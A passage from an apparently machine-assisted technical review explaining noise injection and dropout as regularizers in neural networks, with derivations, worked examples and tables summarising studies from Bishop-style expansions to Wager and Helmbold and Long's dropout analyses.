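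It remains to connect the variance to the gradient when the noise is not small. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which *Lecture Notes on "Random Matrices"* (2020) prove from the central limit theorem, bounds the variance of a function of independent standard Gaussian variables by the average of its squared gradient. Applied to f(x + σg), where g is a standard Gaussian vector, it gives

Var f(x + ξ) ≤ σ² · average of ‖∇f(x + ξ)‖²

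The right-hand side resembles the gradient penalty, but it averages the squared gradient over the noisy inputs instead of evaluating it at x. *Logarithmic Sobolev inequality for diffusion semigroups* (2010) shows that the two sides are equal only when the gradient is constant, so the bound is exact for linear models.

There is also a lower bound, σ²‖∇f_σ(x)‖², which uses the gradient of the noise-averaged network. For a smooth function of one input, it is the first term of a series for the variance,

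σ²(mean of f′)² + (σ⁴/2)(mean of f″)² + …

in which no term is negative and the means are over the noise. *Variance Bounds* (2024) studies decompositions that use higher derivatives in this way. The two bounds enclose the true variance in each of the examples so far.

| Function and input | Lower bound | Variance | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| w·x, any x | σ²‖w‖² | σ²‖w‖² | σ²‖w‖² |
| x² at x = 1, σ = 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
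| max(0, x) at x = 0 | 0.25σ² | 0.341σ² | 0.5σ² |
| 100 · max(0, \|x\| − 0.01) at x = 0, σ = 0.1 | 0 | 36 | 92 |

In the last row, the steep slopes on either side cancel in the lower bound but not in the upper one. Penalizing the average squared gradient at noisy inputs would therefore discourage this function, although penalizing the gradient only at the training input would not.

Gaussian concentration, a related theorem, bounds the probability that the output is far from its mean, f_σ(x). If the slope of f is at most L everywhere, f(x + ξ) differs from f_σ(x) by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−t²/(2L²σ²)). With L = 1 and σ = 0.1, a deviation of 0.4 or more has probability below 0.0007, whatever the dimension d. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves the theorem for smooth functions and extends it by a limiting argument to all functions with bounded slope, including ReLU networks.

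### Noise as heat flow

For losses other than squared error, the split into error and variance is not available, but the heat-flow description of Gaussian noise that Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron give in *Noise Injection* still applies. Think of the loss L as a temperature at each point of the input space. Let it evolve by the heat equation

∂u/∂t = ½Δu, starting from u = L at t = 0

and read off the temperature at time t = σ². The result is exactly the average of L(x + ξ) over Gaussian noise of variance σ². Heat flow quickly fills a narrow dip and takes much longer to change a broad one. The Taylor expansion is the power series of this flow in t, with (σ²/2)ΔL as its first correction.

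If the loss varies as sin(kx), heat flow multiplies its amplitude by exp(−k²σ²/2). The table compares this factor with the first few terms of its series to show when the series is useful.

| kσ | Exact factor | Second-order series | Fourth-order series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.875 | 0.883 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.135 | −1 | 1 |

At kσ = 0.5, the second-order formula is accurate to about 1 percent. At kσ = 2, it has the wrong sign, and adding the fourth-order term makes the result too large. The approximation therefore requires σ to be small compared with the distance over which the loss varies. A kink contains waves with arbitrarily large k, so no σ is small enough there. This is consistent with the shift of order σ at the kink of a ReLU.

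Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron conclude that the quality of the Taylor approximation depends on how smooth the network is over the whole input space, not just at the training points. Assuming such global smoothness, they bound how far the randomly perturbed training loss can deviate from its average. They suggest combining input noise with an explicit smoothness penalty. Rifai and colleagues later found support for this idea using noise plus a Jacobian penalty, at least on handwritten digits.

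### The best function on a finite data set

For squared error, we can find directly how much noise smooths the fit to n training examples if we place no limits on the network. Koistinen and Holmstrom showed in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise* that the best possible function is then a weighted average of the training targets.

During training, each noisy input comes from picking an example (xᵢ, yᵢ) at random and adding noise to xᵢ. Several examples could have produced the same noisy input x. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from example i is

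Pᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/(2σ²))

The network must give a single output at x, and its expected squared error there is Σᵢ Pᵢ(x)(f(x) − yᵢ)². The best output is the mean of the targets weighted by these probabilities, f*(x) = Σᵢ Pᵢ(x)yᵢ. Statisticians use this formula, called the Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression estimator, without any network. Reed and Marks point out that training with noise specifies a target at every x, while ordinary training specifies one only at the training points.

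Two training points are enough to show what this function looks like. Put target 0 at x = 0 and target 1 at x = 1. The formula becomes a sigmoid,

f*(x) = 1/(1 + exp((1 − 2x)/(2σ²)))

whose slope at the midpoint is 1/(4σ²). At σ = 0.5, f* is 0.12 at x = 0 and 0.88 at x = 1, with a slope of 1 at the midpoint. At σ = 0.1, f* fits both targets almost exactly but has a slope of 25 between them, while a straight line through the two points has a slope of only 1.

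Weaker noise thus allows a nearly flat function with a steep jump, and as σ tends to zero, f* copies the target of the nearest training point. The gradient penalty at the training points does not prevent this, because f* is nearly flat at both. The assumption that the network fits the data, which removes the curvature term, holds here, but the gradient penalty is also close to zero and barely reflects the jump. For the gradient penalty to describe the smoothing, σ has to be larger than the spacing between training inputs and smaller than the distance over which the true function varies. In many dimensions, training inputs are usually far apart, so it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

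When the data are dense, f* approaches a blurred version of the mean target m(x). Reed and Marks show that if the inputs are spread uniformly, the blur is simply the average of m over the noise, away from the edges of the data. If the density p(x) of the inputs varies, expanding the formula for f* to order σ² gives

f*(x) ≈ m(x) + (σ²/2) [ Δm + 2∇m·∇p/p ]

The extra term moves the output towards the targets on the side where the data are denser, because more of the noisy inputs that land at x come from that side.

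A real network has a limited number of weights and may not reach f*, so Koistinen and Holmstrom compared networks with kernel regression on the same simulated data. In the regression task, the true function was 0.4 sin x + 0.5, the measurement error had a standard deviation of 0.1, and the network had 40 weights and was trained on ten noisy copies of each example. In the classification task, the two classes were four-dimensional Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and the network had 44 weights. The figures below are averages over 100 repetitions for regression and 25 for classification.

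| Task and measure | Examples | Plain training | Training with noise | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, mean squared distance from the true function | 40 | 0.0218 | 0.0104 | 0.0045 |
| | 80 | 0.0076 | 0.0053 | 0.0025 |
| Classification, error rate | 44 | 28.1% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| | 176 | 21.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |

Training with noise improved the network in every case. The kernel estimator did better than the noise-trained network on the regression task but slightly worse on the classification task, where the lowest possible error rate is 11.6 percent. Koistinen and Holmstrom caution that they chose favourable settings for the regression task and that the noise level "cannot be selected blindly".

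They chose the noise level by leave-one-out cross-validation, picking the level at which noisy copies of the other examples best accounted for each held-out example. In the classification task with 44 examples, this gave average noise standard deviations of about 0.82 for the narrower class and 1.61 for the wider one, or roughly 80 percent of each class's spread. Helpful noise can therefore be far too large for the second-order formula to apply.

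### Few noise draws

All the formulas above average over infinitely many noise vectors. With ℓ fixed noisy copies of an example, the linear model's cross term, 2e(w·ξ) averaged over the copies, has a standard deviation of 2|e|σ‖w‖/√ℓ. For w = (3, 4), σ = 0.1 and an error of 1, this standard deviation is 1/√ℓ and the ridge penalty is 0.25, so the two are equal at ℓ = 16. Averaging over many training examples reduces the randomness, but a model with enough weights can fit whatever remains.

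Dhifallah and Lu worked this out for their random feature model with k trainable weights. Without noise, such a model can fit n examples exactly once k reaches n. The error on new data typically peaks at this interpolation threshold and falls again as k grows further. With ℓ noisy copies of each example, there are nℓ examples to fit, so the threshold moves to k = nℓ. In their simulations, noise reduced the error on new data when k was below this threshold. Above it, the model can fit every noisy copy separately.

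The weighted ridge penalty that noise approaches for large ℓ is ½wᵀRw, added to half the squared error, where w holds the last-layer weights and

R = a²FᵀF + b²I

Here F is the fixed first-layer weight matrix, I is the identity matrix, and a and b depend on σ and on the activation function, the nonlinear function applied in the hidden layer. The formula also replaces the activation function with a new one, which Dhifallah and Lu specify only through three of its averages. Averaging the original activation over the noise gives a function with exactly these three averages. The result is therefore an instance of the exact split into the error of a noise-averaged model plus the variance wᵀRw.

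The term a²‖Fw‖² comes from the linear response of the hidden units to the noise and acts like a gradient penalty. The term b²‖w‖² comes from the rest of the response, which behaves like independent noise in each hidden unit. With a linear activation, b is zero and a is σ, so the total is the ridge penalty on the model's overall input weights Fw.

The sign function, which returns −1 or 1, is an extreme case. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so a gradient penalty at the training points would be zero. For inputs with unit variance and σ = 0.5, the formulas give a² ≈ 0.13 and b² ≈ 0.28, so most of the penalty comes from the nonlinear part.

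Dhifallah and Lu found that the infinite-draw formula matched simulations of noisy training with 70 to 180 copies per example, depending on the setting. Training with fresh noise in every pass over the data uses about that many copies after as many passes, although the network sees each copy only once. In their classification experiments, the error on new data had a single minimum as σ increased, for every activation function they tried.

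## Penalizing the gradient directly, and adding noise inside the network

Small input noise adds (σ²/2)‖J‖² to half the squared error, where J is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the input and ‖J‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Training can therefore use this penalty instead of noise. By the same expansion, noise in each hidden layer adds a penalty on the derivatives of the output with respect to that layer. The penalty is stronger in directions where the noise is stronger.

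### What the penalty costs

An ordinary training step runs the network forwards once to compute the loss and backwards once to differentiate it with respect to the weights. One extra backward pass gives the gradient of a single output with respect to the input, which is one row of the Jacobian. Training must then differentiate the squared length of that row with respect to the weights, which means going back through both the forward pass and the extra backward pass. With one output, the step takes about four passes instead of two. With K outputs, it takes about K + 1 times as many passes as an ordinary step, or 11 times as many for a classifier with 10 classes and 1,001 times as many for one with 1,000.

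A random projection avoids the need for a separate backward pass for each of the K outputs. It multiplies each output by a random sign, adds the results, and takes the gradient of the sum with one backward pass. The squared length of this gradient estimates ‖J‖². For example, if the Jacobian has rows (8, 3) and (1, −1), its squared entries sum to 75. The signs (1, 1) give the gradient (9, 2), with squared length 85, and the signs (1, −1) give (7, 4), with squared length 65. Reversing both signs doesn't change the squared length, so the average over all choices is exactly 75. This works in general because each row contributes its own squared length, since a sign squares to 1, while the products between different rows have random signs and average to zero. A training step with one projection takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary step, however many outputs the network has.

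Noisy training implicitly makes a similar estimate of ‖J‖². To first order, the noise changes the outputs by Jξ, whose squared length averages σ²‖J‖². For the same Jacobian and Gaussian noise, the squared length has a mean of 75σ² and a standard deviation of about 104σ², while the random-sign estimate of ‖J‖² is never off by more than 10. The noise also multiplies the prediction error, which adds the cross term that made few noise draws unreliable in the linear model. The explicit penalty has no cross term, and with a single output it has no sampling variance.

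For cross-entropy, the penalty is the trace of Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, and one backward pass can estimate it too. The estimate is the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the input, where the loss is computed for a label drawn from the network's own probabilities. In the earlier example with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and logit slopes (2, −1, 0), the three possible labels give squared gradients of 0.64, 4.84 and 1.44. Their weighted average is 1.56, which equals the exact trace. Training on this estimate also requires accounting for how the weights affect the sampling probabilities.

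The user can set the strength of the explicit penalty independently of σ. The penalty's main drawback, as in the example with kinks, is that it depends only on slopes at the training points. It also drops the curvature term and all higher-order terms.

### The analytic moment regularizer

Another way to avoid sampling is to calculate how noise changes the network's average output. In *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019) add a second loss to the clean loss. They compute it on the network's mean prediction under Gaussian noise and weight it by α.

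Their method relies on an exact formula for the first layer. Suppose a ReLU unit receives a·x + c, where a holds its weights. Input noise makes this quantity Gaussian with mean μ = a·x + c and standard deviation s = σ‖a‖, so the unit's average output is

μ Φ(μ/s) + s φ(μ/s)

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below the given value. With s = 1, a unit at μ = 1 outputs 1.083 on average instead of 1. The method passes these averages through the remaining layers as if they were ordinary activations. This is exact only if those layers are linear over the range of the noise, but it costs just one extra forward pass.

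For convex losses, the loss of the mean prediction is never larger than the mean loss. For squared error, it is the mean loss without the variance term from the earlier split. For small noise, the method therefore keeps the curvature term and loses the gradient penalty. In a linear model, noise leaves the mean prediction unchanged, so the extra term repeats the clean loss and does not smooth the model.

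Alfadly and colleagues nevertheless found large gains in robustness to random noise. They trained LeNet, a small image classifier, on MNIST and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. For comparison, they trained the same network on data sets with 2, 6, 11 or 21 noisy copies of each image, at five noise levels from 0.125 to 1. Their robustness score is the share of test images whose predicted class stays the same after one random perturbation of length σ√d, averaged over 30 values of σ between 0 and 0.5. A network that gives every image the same class would get a perfect score, so they compared only networks whose accuracy on clean images was close to that of an ordinarily trained one.

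On MNIST, the regularizer matched training with 21 noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, it scored twice as high as the best augmentation result, and on CIFAR-100 it was about 5 percent better. With AlexNet, a larger network, it beat 11-fold augmentation on CIFAR-10 and 6-fold augmentation on CIFAR-100, although the regularized networks could be up to 1.68 and 4.83 percentage points less accurate than ordinarily trained ones.

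The comparison favours the regularizer in one respect. Alfadly and colleagues tried seven values of α and nine noise levels for it, some as high as σ = 20, but only 20 combinations for augmentation on each data set. They then reported the best qualifying network of each kind. Their result is good evidence that a method that takes little computation can make predictions more stable under random noise, but weak evidence about the gradient penalty, which the method leaves out.

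### Noise at every layer

*Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) extends the expansion to noise throughout the network. Let h₀ be the input x and let h₁, h₂ and so on be the activations (outputs) of successive hidden layers. Training adds independent Gaussian noise with variance σₖ² to each unit of every layer hₖ except the final output. The noise from each layer passes through all later layers and accumulates in the output.

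To second order, the average is simple. Products of noise from two different layers average to zero, so the effects of the layers add up. Write Jₖ for the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to hₖ, and H_out for the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. The theorem is

average added loss = ½ Σₖ σₖ² Tr( Jₖᵀ H_out Jₖ ) + remainder

where the sum runs over the input and all hidden layers. Keeping only the input layer gives back the penalty for input noise.

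The main term is never negative when the loss is convex in the outputs. Each column of Jₖ contains the derivatives of all the outputs with respect to one unit of layer k. For a column c, the trace includes cᵀH_out c, the second derivative of the loss in the direction c, which is zero or positive for a convex loss. For half the squared error, H_out is the identity matrix and the term is ½ Σₖ σₖ²‖Jₖ‖². For cross-entropy, each column's contribution is a probability-weighted variance, as it was for input noise. Camuto and colleagues wanted a term with a constant sign because a penalty that changes sign between batches does not give training a consistent objective.

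The theorem does not itself show that the main term dominates, because the remainder includes curvature terms that are also of order σₖ². Instead of using Bishop's argument about the minimum, Camuto and colleagues argue that wide networks are nearly linear early in training, and then measure the remainder.

In the two-layer linear model f(x) = v·u·x, with noise of variance σ² at both the input and the hidden unit, input noise raises the expected half squared error by ½σ²u²v² and hidden noise raises it by ½σ²v². The input term depends only on the overall slope uv, while the hidden term also depends on how that slope is split between the layers. The total is σ² for u = v = 1 but 0.505σ² for u = 10 and v = 0.1, although both settings compute the same function. Larger activations and smaller later weights can therefore remove most of the hidden-noise penalty. The same is true in ReLU networks,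 because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

### Frequencies, and why later layers pay more

Any reasonable function is a combination of waves of different frequencies. When the inputs are spread evenly, the gradient penalty is a sum over frequencies ω of ω² times the squared amplitude at ω. For example, sin(10x) has the same amplitude as sin x but 100 times the mean squared slope. When the inputs are spread unevenly, the density of the data mixes different frequencies together, and Camuto and colleagues derive a formula that includes this effect. In both cases, the penalty is largest for rapid variation.

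Input noise penalizes rapidly oscillating functions less than the gradient penalty does. For f(x) = sin(ωx) with evenly spread inputs, the gradient penalty is σ²ω²/4, while half the output variance caused by the noise is ¼(1 − exp(−σ²ω²)). At σω = 0.5 these are 0.063 and 0.055. At σω = 10 they are 25 and 0.25. The second value stays small because a sine wave's output stays between −1 and 1 however strong the noise is.

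Camuto and colleagues also argue that the penalty is strongest near the output. By the chain rule, the derivative of one layer with respect to the previous one appears in the Jacobian of every earlier layer, so the first hidden layer's derivative appears once in the sum, in J₀, and the k-th layer's appears k times. In the linear example, u appears in one part of the penalty and v in both. They conclude that each layer should learn a function with less high-frequency content than the layer before it.

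To test this, Camuto and colleagues trained ReLU networks with six layers of 256 units to fit a sum of ten sine waves with random phases and frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles per unit. One group trained without noise, another with noise of variance 0.1 in every layer but the last, and a third with the explicit penalty. Averaged over ten runs, the networks trained with noise learned lower-frequency functions than those trained without it. Camuto and colleagues describe this as avoiding overfitting, but the high frequencies were part of the target, so suppressing them also makes the fit worse. Noise of this variance would also be large on the input, since its standard deviation is 0.32 and even the slowest wave repeats every 0.2 units.

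In the same networks, the squared size of the layer-to-layer derivatives decreased from each layer to the next with noise, and followed no such order without it. This agrees with the counting argument, but it does not prove that later layers compute slower waves, because the rescaling in the linear example also makes later derivatives smaller without changing the function.

### Testing the penalty against the noise

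Camuto and colleagues compared the main term with the remainder in six-layer networks of 256 units per layer. They used noise variances of 0.1, 0.25, 1 and 4 at every layer and 250 random initializations, each with a batch of 32 examples. The data came from CIFAR-10 for classification and Boston house prices for regression. They estimated the remainder by averaging the loss over 1,000 noise draws and subtracting the clean loss and the main term. The main term was larger than the remainder in every case, even at variance 4. It also stayed larger through the first 100 training steps in ten networks that they tracked.

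These measurements support their argument about early training but do not cover later training, when the network has become more nonlinear. The test is also loose. If the remainder were positive and 90 percent as large as the main term, the main term would pass the test but account for only about 53 percent of the effect of noise.

Camuto and colleagues trained convolutional networks and four-layer fully connected networks on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, using either noise of variance 0.1 or the explicit penalty. The two methods gave nearly identical test loss throughout training, and both differed clearly from training without either. The same happened on the house-price data. In smaller networks, the trace of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights also followed nearly the same path under noise and under the penalty. They take this as a sign that the networks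 follow almost identical trajectories, though two networks can match on both test loss and Hessian trace and still have different weights.

For the classification runs, they simplified the penalty by dropping the products between the gradients of different logits. They justify this with measurements on small trained networks, where these products were small, though less so at the input layer. In the three-class example above, the simplified penalty is proportional to 0.21 · 4 + 0.16 · 1 = 1.00, compared with the exact 1.56. If all the logits had the same nonzero slope, the exact penalty would be zero but the simplified one would not. The matching curves therefore show that an approximation to the main term is good enough to reproduce the effect of noise in these networks.

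Noise in every layer also shrank the derivatives with respect to the input more than input noise alone did. Camuto and colleagues then added random noise to test images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Accuracy fell most slowly for two-layer networks trained with noise in all layers or with the explicit penalty. Both methods also improved calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and how often it is right. The test used only random noise, so it measures average-case robustness.

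### Noise along the data

So far the noise has had the same variance in every direction. If the noise has covariance matrix C instead, the gradient penalty for a single output becomes ½ ∇fᵀC∇f, which does not penalize the gradient along directions with no noise.

Data often lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, which is one reason to choose the directions in which the gradient is penalized. Suppose the inputs lie on the unit circle and the gradient at the point (1, 0) is (5, 1). The circle runs vertically there, so only the second component describes how the output changes along the data. Isotropic noise penalizes 5² + 1² = 26, of which 25 comes from changes in the direction that leaves the circle, while noise along the tangent penalizes only 1.

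Jacobsen and colleagues compared isotropic noise with three kinds that follow the data surface. Tangent noise removes the part of a Gaussian vector that points off the surface, so to second order it penalizes only the tangential part of the gradient, under their assumption that the network fits the training data. On a curved surface, a large step along the tangent still ends up off the data. Geodesic noise corrects this by moving the same distance along the straightest path on the surface. Brownian noise moves the point in many small random steps on the surface.

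They generated 200 training points on each of six surfaces in three dimensions, or 40 on a randomly deformed sphere, and trained a network with three layers of 64 units to learn a function on the surface. The table gives each method's mean squared error at its best noise level, relative to training without noise and averaged over five runs. A value below 1 means noise helped.

| Surface | Isotropic | Tangent | Geodesic | Brownian |
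|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squeezed sphere | 1.01 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Deformed sphere | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Thick ring | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Thin ring | 1.24 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| Swiss roll | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Only the Swiss roll, a sheet rolled into a spiral, shows a clear benefit. The three surface methods have standard errors of 0.06 to 0.07 there. On the other surfaces the differences are within the uncertainty, which reaches 0.26 on the deformed sphere. On the spiral, isotropic noise can push a point towards a layer that is close in space but far away along the sheet, where the target may be quite different. The network then averages targets from both layers, as in the kernel formula for finite data.

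Jacobsen and colleagues expect larger gains in high dimensions, where a random vector is almost perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface. Their experiments use surfaces with known formulas, but for real data a user would first have to estimate the surface.

### Noise on language-model embeddings

A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector called an embedding. *PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds Gaussian noise only to the embeddings of special tokens, the markers that structure a prompt. This noise also has a chosen covariance, and the same expansion gives an extra loss of σ²/2 times the sum of second derivatives with respect to those embeddings. The paper cites Bishop for interpreting this as a regularizer.

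Their aim, however, is more varied output. They pair each training prompt with several correct answers and keep the noise when the model is in use, so that different noise vectors lead to different answers. On a story-writing benchmark, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with noise scored 51.0 out of 100 for quality with noise in use and 45.4 without it. A model trained on the same data without any noise scored 41.8. Xu and colleagues conclude that the noise works as a signal for selecting answers, not as a training regularizer whose effect is already in the weights.

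Their explanation of how the model learns to use this signal is less convincing. They argue that a model that commits to different answers for different noise vectors has the same expected loss as one that ignores the noise. But training draws the noise independently of the answer, and the log loss is convex in the probability. A model that always gives the noise-averaged probabilities therefore has an expected loss at least as low, and strictly lower if the noise had changed the probabilities of the training answers. The objective favours ignoring the noise, so the measured gain needs another explanation.

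### Noise that grows with activity

Noise inside a network can also depend on the activations. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, give each hidden unit with activation h zero-mean Gaussian noise of variance σ²|h|^α. With α = 0, the noise is additive. With α = 1, its variance is proportional to |h|, as in a Poisson process, a common model of how biological neurons fire. With α = 2, the noise is multiplicative, as in dropout.

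For a network with one hidden layer and noise in that layer, the output is linear in the noise, so there is no curvature term and the penalty is exact at any σ. The expected squared error rises by

σ² Σ W²ⱼᵢ |hᵢ|^α

where Wⱼᵢ is the weight from hidden unit i to output j and the sum runs over both. With α = 0 this is weight decay on the output weights. Qian and colleagues suggest that additive noise acts like weight decay in deeper networks too, but the theorem for noise at every layer gives a penalty on the Jacobians, which depend on products of weights from several layers.

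The exponent α also determines whether rescaling the weights can reduce the penalty. In the linear example at x = 1, changing from u = v = 1 to u = 10 and v = 0.1 cuts the hidden-noise penalty by a factor of 100 for additive noise and by a factor of 10 for Poisson-like noise. Multiplicative noise grows in proportion to the activation, so its penalty does not change.

Qian and colleagues tested whether such noise leads a network to separate independent tasks. Their network had four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 units, and each output was a different random nonlinear function of just one input. A fully connected network can solve this while mixing all four inputs in its hidden layers. To look for separate groups, they clustered the units by where their incoming weights came from. With σ = 0.1, four clear groups, one for each input, appeared for α = 1 and α = 2, but none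 appeared for additive noise. A linear network with α = 2, trained to copy its inputs, did not form groups either.

The penalty can produce the same structure without noise. Qian and colleagues summed the products of squared weights and activations over all layers, ignoring how noise travels from one layer to the next, and training with this penalty again gave four groups. Weight decay did not produce the groups. Penalizing only the activations did, but it left some units permanently inactive. Weighting each activation by its outgoing weights avoids this problem, because a unit with almost no influence on the next layer has almost no penalty and can become active again.

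Stronger noise produced clearer groups but a higher test loss. The groups also needed a lot of data to form, and the number of training points required grew exponentially with the number of independent inputs. Once the groups had formed, networks trained with the product penalty had lower error than those trained with weight decay when both received multiplicative noise of strength 0.1 at test time.

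## Dropout as noise that depends on the data

Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to control overfitting, and it soon became standard. Each time the network processes a training example, dropout sets each unit in the chosen layers to zero with probability δ and multiplies the surviving units by 1/(1−δ). Here δ is a probability, not a perturbation of the input. At prediction time the network uses all its units.

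The rescaling turns deletion into noise with mean zero. A unit with activation h changes by −h with probability δ and by hδ/(1−δ) with probability 1−δ. These changes average to zero, and their variance is

δh² + (1−δ) · δ²h²/(1−δ)² = λh², where λ = δ/(1−δ)

Gaussian input noise has the same variance at every input, while the variance of dropout noise is proportional to the squared activation. At δ = 0.5, λ is 1 and the standard deviation of the noise equals the magnitude of the activation, so a small-noise expansion may not be accurate.

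### The exact penalty in linear regression

Apply dropout to the inputs of the linear model f(x) = β·x. The noise changes the output by a sum of independent terms, one for each feature, and the term for feature j has variance λx_j²β_j². The product of the noise and the prediction error averages to zero, as it does for additive noise, which leaves

average of ½(noisy output − y)² = ½(β·x − y)² + ½ · δ/(1−δ) · Σⱼ x_j²β_j²

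This holds for every δ because the output is linear in the noise.

For x = (1, 3), β = (0.5, 0.2) and δ = 0.5, the clean output is 1.1. Dropout gives 0, 1, 1.2 or 2.2 with equal probability. The variance of these outputs is 0.61, and the penalty is half of that, 0.305. The first feature contributes 0.125 and the second 0.18, although the second has the smaller weight. Additive noise would penalize the first feature more, since its penalty is proportional to 0.25 for the first feature and 0.04 for the second.

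Over a data set, the penalty on β_j² is proportional to the sum of x_j² over the examples. Dropout is therefore ridge regression on features first scaled to the same mean square. Changing a feature's units from metres to millimetres makes its weight 1,000 times smaller and leaves the penalty unchanged. If the features are uncorrelated, dropout multiplies every unpenalized weight by 1−δ, whatever the feature's scale. Additive noise, by contrast, mainly shrinks the weights of features that vary little.

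If two features are always equal, only the sum of their weights affects the clean output, and splitting the weight evenly between them halves the penalty compared with putting it all on one. At δ = 0.5, a lone feature keeps half its unpenalized weight, while the pair keeps two thirds of its combined unpenalized weight.

### Generalized linear models and rare features

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended this analysis to generalized linear models. In these models the loss on an example is

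A(β·x) − y(β·x)

plus a part that does not depend on β, where A is a convex function. With A(z) = z²/2 this is linear regression, and with A(z) = ln(1 + exp(z)) it is logistic regression, a classifier with a linear score and labels 0 and 1. The noise doesn't change the average of y(β·x), because that part is linear in x. The penalty is therefore the average of A at the noisy score minus A at the clean score. It is never negative, because A is convex, and it does not depend on the label. There is no curvature term because the score is a linear function of the input.

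Expanding A to second order gives

½ · δ/(1−δ) · Σᵢ A″(β·xᵢ) Σⱼ x_ij²β_j²

where i runs over the training examples. For logistic regression A″ is p(1−p), with p the predicted probability of class 1. Wager and colleagues interpret this through the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine each weight. At the best weights for unlimited data, the average of A″(β·xᵢ)x_ij² over the examples estimates the Fisher information for weight j. The dropout penalty is then a ridge penalty on features rescaled by the square root of their Fisher information, so that each weight is penalized according to how precisely the data determine it.

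The formula penalizes a rare feature only in the examples where it appears. Suppose word A has weight 0.5 and occurs in all 100 documents, while word B has weight 4.1 and occurs in only two. Each word counts as 1 when present. The model predicts p = 0.62 for a document with only A and p = 0.99 for one with both. At δ = 0.5, the second-order penalty is 2.88 for A and 0.17 for B. Ridge regression would penalize B 67 times as much as A, and so would additive noise, because its penalty multiplies the sum of squared weights by a single factor.

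B's penalty is small partly because the model is confident whenever B appears. Wager and colleagues add that a rare, predictive feature escapes the penalty only if the other features present support the same confident prediction.

They tested the idea on simulated data with 50 useful features, each active in 4 percent of examples, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. They scaled all features to the same expected mean square, so normalization alone could not explain a difference. With 75 training examples and the best settings for each method, dropout correctly classified 73 percent of the test examples containing a useful feature, and ridge 66 percent. Only a fifth of the examples contained a useful feature, so accuracy over the whole test set was 55 percent for dropout and 53 percent for ridge.

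Dropout was more accurate than ridge-penalized logistic regression on each of six text-classification tasks, by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. Wager and colleagues trained with the second-order formula instead of random deletions, so the gain came from the penalty and not from randomness in training. Because the penalty needs no labels, they could also estimate it from unlabelled documents. This raised accuracy on five tasks but lowered it from 81.23 to 80.33 percent on the sixth, a set of film reviews. On a larger set of reviews with 25,000 labelled documents, adding 50,000 unlabelled ones raised accuracy from 91.31 to 91.98 percent. The best earlier result in their comparison was 91.22 percent. They report no error bars for these tasks, so the consistent advantage of dropout over ridge is better evidence than any single difference.

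### Where the second-order formula misleads

For each of the two documents with both words, the second-order penalty is 0.084, but the exact penalty is 0.242. The slope and curvature of A at the clean score do not reflect how unsure the model becomes when B is dropped. Wager and colleagues found the same pattern with Gaussian noise, where the formula slightly overestimates the penalty near p = 0.5 and underestimates it for confident predictions. In one of their text tasks, the formula stayed close to the exact dropout penalty for most of training and became slightly less accurate at the end, when the model was very confident.

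Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, analysed the exact dropout penalty for logistic regression. If only one weight is nonzero, the average penalty per example never exceeds δ · ln 2 times the fraction of examples where the corresponding feature is nonzero, however large the weight becomes. A squared-weight penalty, by contrast, grows without limit. The dropout penalty is bounded because a prediction that relies on a single feature loses that feature only a fraction δ of the time, and its loss then rises from almost zero to ln 2, the loss of a coin flip.

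Several weights can reduce or increase one another's penalty. The table shows this for x = (1, 1) and δ = 0.5.

| Weights | Sum of squared weights | Second-order penalty | Exact penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 16 | 0.141 | 0.329 |
| (4, 4) | 32 | 0.005 | 0.173 |
| (4, −4) | 32 | 4.0 | 1.65 |

Adding a second weight of the same sign nearly halves the exact penalty, because the score falls to zero only when both features drop out, which happens a quarter of the time. The penalty is largest when the two weights cancel, because dropping just one feature then produces a large score where the full input gives zero. Helmbold and Long prove that the penalty grows without limit as two such weights grow together. The penalty is not convex in the weights, and no convex function approximates it to within any constant factor, although the full dropout objective is convex.

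These differences can decide which method finds the right classifier. Helmbold and Long describe data with an even number n of features, where every label is 1. The first feature agrees with the label 90 percent of the time. Of the others, a random n/2 agree and n/2 − 1 disagree in each example, so a majority vote among them is always right. Training with a weak squared-weight penalty finds a perfect classifier. Dropout with δ = 0.5 penalizes the disagreeing votes and relies too much on the first feature, so its classifier is wrong at least 10 percent of the time when n is above 125.

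The reverse happens for three examples with label 1, at (1, 0), (−0.001, 1) and (0.1, −1). To classify the third correctly, the first weight must be more than ten times the second. With suitable probabilities for the three points, a squared-weight penalty of moderate strength keeps the first weight too small, and the classifier misclassifies at least one seventh of the data. Dropout allows a large weight on a nearly perfect feature and makes no errors for any δ up to 0.5.

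### Linear networks

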